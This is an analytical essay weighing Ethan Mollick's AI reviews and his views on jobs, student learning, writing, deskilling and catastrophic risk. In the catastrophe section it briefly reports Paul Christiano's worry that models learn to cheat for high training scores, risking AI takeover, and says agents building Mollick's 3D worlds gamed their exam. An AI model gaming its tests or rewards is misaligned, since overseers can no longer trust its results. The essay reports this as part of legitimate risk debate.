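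The comparison reflects badly on an independent reviewer, but it is a little unfair. Mollick published on launch day, when the row was only beginning, and he may not have known about the hidden limits. He did tell readers that the safeguards ruled out cybersecurity work, and he called the model "the ultimate black box" because it made hundreds of choices he couldn't follow. Still, his review told readers what Fable 5 could do, such as finding out how often ships sail to Pitcairn Island, without warning them that its abilities might be secretly limited.

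Others shared his high opinion of these models once they could use them. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, written after the release, praises Fable 5 at least as highly as Mollick did. Mowshowitz recommended Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, though he thought it no better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. Epoch AI graded six models on its own staff's work and ranked Fable 5.2 first.

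These comparisons could reveal a large bias towards a company but not a small one, because Mollick doesn't rate models on a fixed scale. He gave Gemini 3 and GPT-5.5 much the same job, writing a paper from his old crowdfunding data. In November 2025 he compared Gemini 3's result to the work of a competent graduate student, and the following April he compared GPT-5.5's to a good second-year PhD project.

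Disclosure doesn't solve this. Readers who know that OpenAI gave Mollick early access can be careful, but they don't know how much to discount what he says. He could also be honest about his ties and still be influenced by them without noticing. Showing the same task done by several models helps more. For the GPT-5.5 review, he asked a range of models, from OpenAI's o3 to the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, to simulate a harbour town growing over 6,000 years. He posted every answer, so readers could compare the towns and decide for themselves.

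Critics have incentives too. A writer known for AI scepticism may lose subscribers by admitting that a new model is good, and a teacher whose course depends on take-home essays has reason to hope that chatbots stay bad at writing them. If a motive were enough to dismiss Mollick's reviews, it would be enough to dismiss theirs. But sceptics don't need a company's goodwill to do their work, since they can wait for the launch and buy a subscription.

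The more useful criticism is of his work, and doesn't depend on knowing anything about his relations with Google. Thinking A.I.des' *Gemini 3 Pro Is Here?!* pointed out a contradiction on the first page of the crowdfunding paper in his Gemini 3 review. The title referred to a "trade-off" in how distinctive a product should be, but according to the abstract there wasn't one. Mollick had listed several weaknesses in the paper and missed that. The blogger also asked why Mollick hadn't given the same task to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which he had rated the weakest of the major models only a week earlier.

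## Does he play down harms, and what does he say ignoring AI would cost?

Mollick's critics worry about what AI will do to jobs, schools and writing, and about who will profit from it. He shares many of these worries. He usually replies that people can still choose how to use the technology, so for each harm it matters who gets to choose.

### Jobs

Dave Karpf criticised Mollick directly in 2023, after Mollick had written about the creative gains people could get from working with AI. Mark Carrigan quotes Karpf in *The three forces that will drive the rollout of generative AI* on what he expected to matter instead. Karpf expected start-ups to promise investors more than they could deliver. He expected existing firms to use AI to cut costs, as some media companies were already doing, although it could not match even a replacement-level journalist. He also expected AI companies to seek long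 service contracts with governments and older industries, where overpromising is also profitable.

Carrigan liked the passage but thought Karpf and Mollick could both be right, which left him swinging between "creative excitement and sociological despair". His view seems fair, because Karpf's argument is about who buys AI and why, and doesn't address how much one curious person can do with it.

Mollick came closest to an answer three years later, in an interview for Axios titled *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026). Mills asked him whether companies would use AI well when their chief executives were under pressure to deliver profits. He replied that most chief executives he talks to know that "pure automation is not what they want either", because firing all your staff doesn't build a competitive advantage.

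This is weak evidence. Executives who talk to a professor known for human-AI teamwork may not be the ones most eager to cut staff, and any who are may not tell him. A firm can also cut a third of its jobs without wanting "pure automation". The media companies Karpf described were trying to save money, which is a different aim from getting ahead of rivals.

In Sana's *A case for friction, mentorship, and experimentation in the AI era*, a 2026 podcast, Mollick said that every middle manager would rather give a junior employee's work to AI, because people make mistakes, complain and sometimes don't show up. If he is right, a company could lose most of its entry-level jobs even if its executives never decided to cut them.

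He also described a small security software firm, StrongDM, that has gone much further. Its employees may not write code or even look at it, and each must spend $1,000 a day on AI. AI agents write the software and other agents test it, while people set the direction and approve the result. Mollick thinks this is ultimately the wrong approach, because a company that leaves every decision to Claude will get the same kind of decision every time.

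When Sana's host asked whether white-collar jobs would still exist in two years, Mollick said "Obviously." For the longer run, he relies on economists' O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, some tasks in a job matter so much that doing them badly ruins the rest. If a job has ten such tasks and an AI gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, it will get all ten right only about 60 per cent of the time. The employer still needs a person, whose skill at the tasks AI does less reliably becomes more valuable.

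Mollick accepts that, under the model, a job is safe only while AI is bad at something essential in it. He told Sana that programmers' key task has already moved from writing good code to managing its production, and that AI may take that over next. He also doesn't promise an easy time, saying that the industrial revolutions left people with more jobs than before but "they all kind of suck to live through".

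So he doesn't deny the harm to workers, but he lacks a way to prevent it. He told Mills that governments should encourage companies to use AI to help people do their jobs rather than to automate those jobs, but he named no law, tax or subsidy that would do this. If Karpf is right that cost-cutting drives employers, telling them that helping workers is a better strategy won't be enough to prevent the harm.

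### Learning

Some of the best evidence of harm comes from Mollick's own university. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. It ran in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, and took up four 90-minute maths sessions.

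One group practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. A second used a version, designed with teachers' input, that gave hints but not answers. The third had only traditional resources such as textbooks, according to Knowledge at Wharton. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than students without AI, but 17 per cent lower in the exam. (These are relative differences. If the students without AI averaged 60 out of 100 in the exam, the chatbot group would have averaged about 50.) The researchers think students used the chatbot as a "crutch". The tutor version's hints prevented this harm. Students who used it scored 127 per cent higher in practice but only matched the students without AI in the exam, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

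The study covered one school and one subject, with a model that is now very old. But a better model would not obviously help, since students would be even more tempted to rely on a chatbot that is right more often.

Mollick reported the 17 per cent drop prominently in *Against "Brain Damage"*, a One Useful Thing post from July 2025. He was responding to a scare about an MIT study in which students wrote essays unaided, with Google or with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users remembered less of what they had written. Four months later, nine of them wrote again without it. They did worse than students who had started without AI, and showed less brain activity. Mollick pointed out that the study was small, that the students who had started without AI had to use it the second time, and that nobody had suffered brain damage. But he agreed that "unthinking use can damage our thinking", and advised readers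 to write before turning to AI, as he does.

He set several encouraging studies against the Turkish one. The most striking was a World Bank experiment in Nigeria, where a six-week after-school programme with a GPT-4 tutor and teachers' guidance had more than twice the effect of some of the best educational interventions. Mollick himself noted that the comparison group got no extra teaching. The gains may have come partly from the additional lessons.

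He was less careful on the Sana podcast, where he said that the Penn team that found the harm also got a "very large impact" once it built an AI tutor. If he meant the Turkish experiment, his claim is true of the practice sessions but not the exam. He may have had a later study in mind, but he didn't name one.

His hopes also depend on teachers, who may take shortcuts of their own. He told WBUR about a Walton Family Foundation and Gallup survey in which teachers who used AI saved six hours a week. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers behind the Turkish experiment, has since studied 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a chain of private schools in Turkey. The draft paper is titled "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching", and Sungu suspects that teachers let AI produce homework and lesson plans with hardly any input, according to FutureEd's *From the Field*. Saving time this way can make lessons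 worse.

Mollick ended his 2025 post by telling readers that their thinking "is up to you", but his own account of the experiment suggests otherwise. He had explained that even well-meaning students can learn less, because chatbots do the work for them by default. The two AI groups differed in the software they used, and a fifteen-year-old doesn't choose a school's software. By 2026 he was putting more of the responsibility on institutions. He told Sana that a teacher could make 80 per cent of the grade depend on work done without AI, which would give students a reason to learn. He also said that people worry too much about removing friction when "adding friction at the right points might be really important."

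### Writing and the loss of skills

Mollick warned early about what AI would do to writing. In *AI's ability to write for us*, an excerpt from *Co-Intelligence*, Mollick (2024) predicts that every major office program will soon have a button that produces a first draft. He calls it "The Button" and expects people to press it because starting with something is much easier than starting with nothing. According to the excerpt's headline, this will cause "a crisis of meaning".

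In his May 2026 essay *The Worst Use Case for Generative AI is Writing*, John Warner, a former writing teacher who publishes as the Biblioracle, names Mollick as one of his most important guides to AI. He also admits to sometimes calling him "the AI-whisperer for the consultant class", with a mix of envy and derision. Warner was pleased to find Mollick complaining that AI posts online are "meaning-shaped attention vampires", which take effort to read but aren't worth it, though he thinks Mollick should have gone further.

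Mollick and Warner disagree about what a good writer should do with AI. Mollick has it play different readers to find out whether he has missed something. Warner calls this "kind of bullshitty", because imagining a reader is one of the skills that make someone a writer, and people who leave it to a chatbot stop practising it. He thinks the balance Mollick recommends is "all downside" for writing.

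Warner has a point about imagined readers, especially for students who have not yet learned to imagine any. His case is weaker on checking facts. Mollick told Mills that AI had found errors in his new book and even in the sources he cited, and imagining an audience won't help a writer catch a wrong figure in somebody else's paper. But AI can also introduce errors. Warner cites as a warning Steven Rosenbaum, whose book about AI and truth contained quotations that AI had made up, and who told Wired he would rather stop writing than stop using AI.

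Mollick worries about deskilling at work at least as much as his critics do. He told Sana that apprenticeship suited everyone for 4,000 years, because juniors did cheap work and learned the trade by doing it. He says this "all broke this last summer", when using AI became both faster and better for almost any junior employee. He thinks experts are doing very well because they can judge what an AI produces, but that nobody has worked out how to train new experts.

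He gave no data for that date, and "every junior employee" is surely too many. His high opinion of the models makes him overstate this harm, just as it can make him overstate the benefits. He had already warned in *Co-Intelligence* in 2024 that novices could lose the chance to build skills if AI took over their early tasks.

His remedy is for companies to test what people can do unaided, for instance by having them present a subject to colleagues who question them on it. This would work, but it costs money, and the benefit may go to whichever firm hires the employee next.

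### What the first book leaves out

Sakar and Nayak (2026), in *Co-Intelligence and the Reconfiguration of Human Work and Learning*, say Mollick's book acknowledges questions of power, data ownership and corporate concentration but never analyses them at length. They also think it says too little about the politics and economics of AI in the global south. This matters for one of his biggest hopes, that AI could bring one-to-one tutoring to children everywhere, because how much that reduces inequality will depend on what the tutor costs and who owns it.

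Otherwise the reviewers admire the book, calling it one of the most "balanced and intellectually responsible" contributions to the debate. Their praise shouldn't count for much, because the journal accepted the review two days after receiving it and their list of Mollick's four rules leaves out two, treating AI like a person and assuming it will improve. Their complaint about power is more persuasive, since they had no wish to find fault.

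Leonard Waks's *Review of Co-Intelligence* (2025) cites twelve works besides the book. Five are about AI and electricity, three are about jobs, and two are about people who had breakdowns while using ChatGPT. All ten appeared after the book, so Mollick could not have drawn on them. He has had opportunities to do so since, but in his WBUR interview, electricity came up only as an earlier technology to compare with AI.

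The book does deal with some harms. An unofficial outline of *Co-Intelligence* by expanding.mind, which is a weak source, lists material on bias, including AI pictures in which 97 per cent of judges are men, on how human feedback gives models a Western outlook, and on people's emotional attachment to chatbots. This fits Mollick's method, as he is good on harms that someone can find by using a model and weaker on those that come from electricity generation or company decisions.

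### Catastrophe

Mollick doesn't dismiss the fear that AI could kill or overpower humanity. According to the same outline, his first book gave experts' estimates of a 2 to 12 per cent chance that AI would kill a tenth of all people by 2100. On WBUR he called the risk "very real" and said he didn't know who was right about it.

Mollick told Mills on 2 November 2026 that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse," but he fears that the subject is "stealing all the attention" from a thousand other things that are already going to happen. One of them is impersonation. On WBUR he cloned his own voice from a thirty-second monologue and said the result was probably good enough to fool most voice checks at banks. He advised families to agree on a secret password.

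That same month Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Forbes Australia reported the remark in *'Sock puppets'*. The concern is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to get those scores by cheating. The agents that built Mollick's 3D worlds had gamed their exam in a similar way, though harmlessly.

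If Christiano is right, Mollick has his priorities in the wrong order, because a takeover would end people's choices about jobs and schools too, but Mollick's order makes more sense if the danger is small or decades away. Their disagreement is largely about probability and timing, and Mollick gave Axios no estimate of either. He told Sana that an Anthropic co-founder saw a 40 to 60 per cent chance of AI scientists improving AI by 2028. He replied that the result might be less dramatic than people expect, as long as AI stays jagged.

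He also offers no evidence that worrying about extinction leaves less concern for jobs. Some safety work addresses both everyday harms and extreme ones. On WBUR he praised the parts of the Trump administration's AI plan about testing models better, understanding their decisions and increasing control over them. All three would help against both a biased hiring tool and an AI takeover.

His approach to regulation suits near-term harms much better than catastrophic ones. He told WBUR that nobody can anticipate every risk, so experts should respond fast to problems as they emerge, much as governments regulated the uses of electricity. This is sensible for cloned voices, because a bank can change its checks after the first frauds, but it is no help against a disaster that leaves nobody able to respond.

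### The cost of ignoring AI

Mollick worries that the people who would make good critics of AI will "just sit it out". He hasn't set out the argument formally, but in his interviews with WBUR and Sana it goes roughly like this:

1. AI is already changing work and education, whether or not any particular person uses it.
2. The only way to know what it is good or bad for is to use it.
3. So people who refuse to use it can't judge it well.
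4. If they stay out of the discussion, technology companies will decide how everyone else uses it.
5. So critics should use AI.

The first premise is hard to dispute, at least for a professor who says that "everybody is using AI to write papers".

The second claim is too strong. Using AI is probably the best way for an accountant to find out which parts of accounting it does badly. But the Turkish students used a chatbot for hours and, by Mollick's own account, came away thinking they had learned a lot. An exam and a comparison group showed that they hadn't. Someone who has read that experiment, by Bastani and colleagues, but has never used ChatGPT knows more about its effect on homework than most users do. You also can't learn anything about electricity or the ownership of data from using AI yourself.

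The fourth premise is partly right. Companies do gain when informed critics leave. A high school English teacher of twenty years made the point well in a comment under Warner's essay, writing that schools kept social media out of the classroom and so lost the chance to prepare students for it. But understanding AI doesn't give anyone a say in how an employer uses it. Mollick told Sana that people in organisations have agency "if you are given it", and junior employees usually aren't given it. Refusing to use AI can also be a way of taking part, because if enough schools followed Warner and taught writing without it, the companies selling to schools would notice.

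So the argument supports learning about AI, which for most critics should include some time using it, but it doesn't support adopting it. Warner had ChatGPT write a sample of his newspaper column for one chapter of his book, to show how it differed from his real columns, and he remained a critic. Mollick seems to accept this distinction. He told WBUR's host that she could decide not to use AI for her interview questions, as long as she tried it first.

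It may be hard to try AI and then stop. Mollick cites surveys in which teachers doubt AI until they start using it and then like it, and he treats this as a reason to start. But people can like a tool that does them no good, and he has called these systems "seductive". Someone who avoids AI for fear of becoming dependent on it has a reasonable concern.

He also argues that competition is a reason to adopt AI. If your colleagues are all secretly using it, he told Sana, you would be foolish to struggle on without it. That is probably true for the employee, but it is a reason to give in to pressure whether or not the work improves. If everyone in an office followed this advice, there might be no one left who could check what the AI produces. Mollick sees this problem and wants employers to set aside some time for work without AI and judge people on that work.
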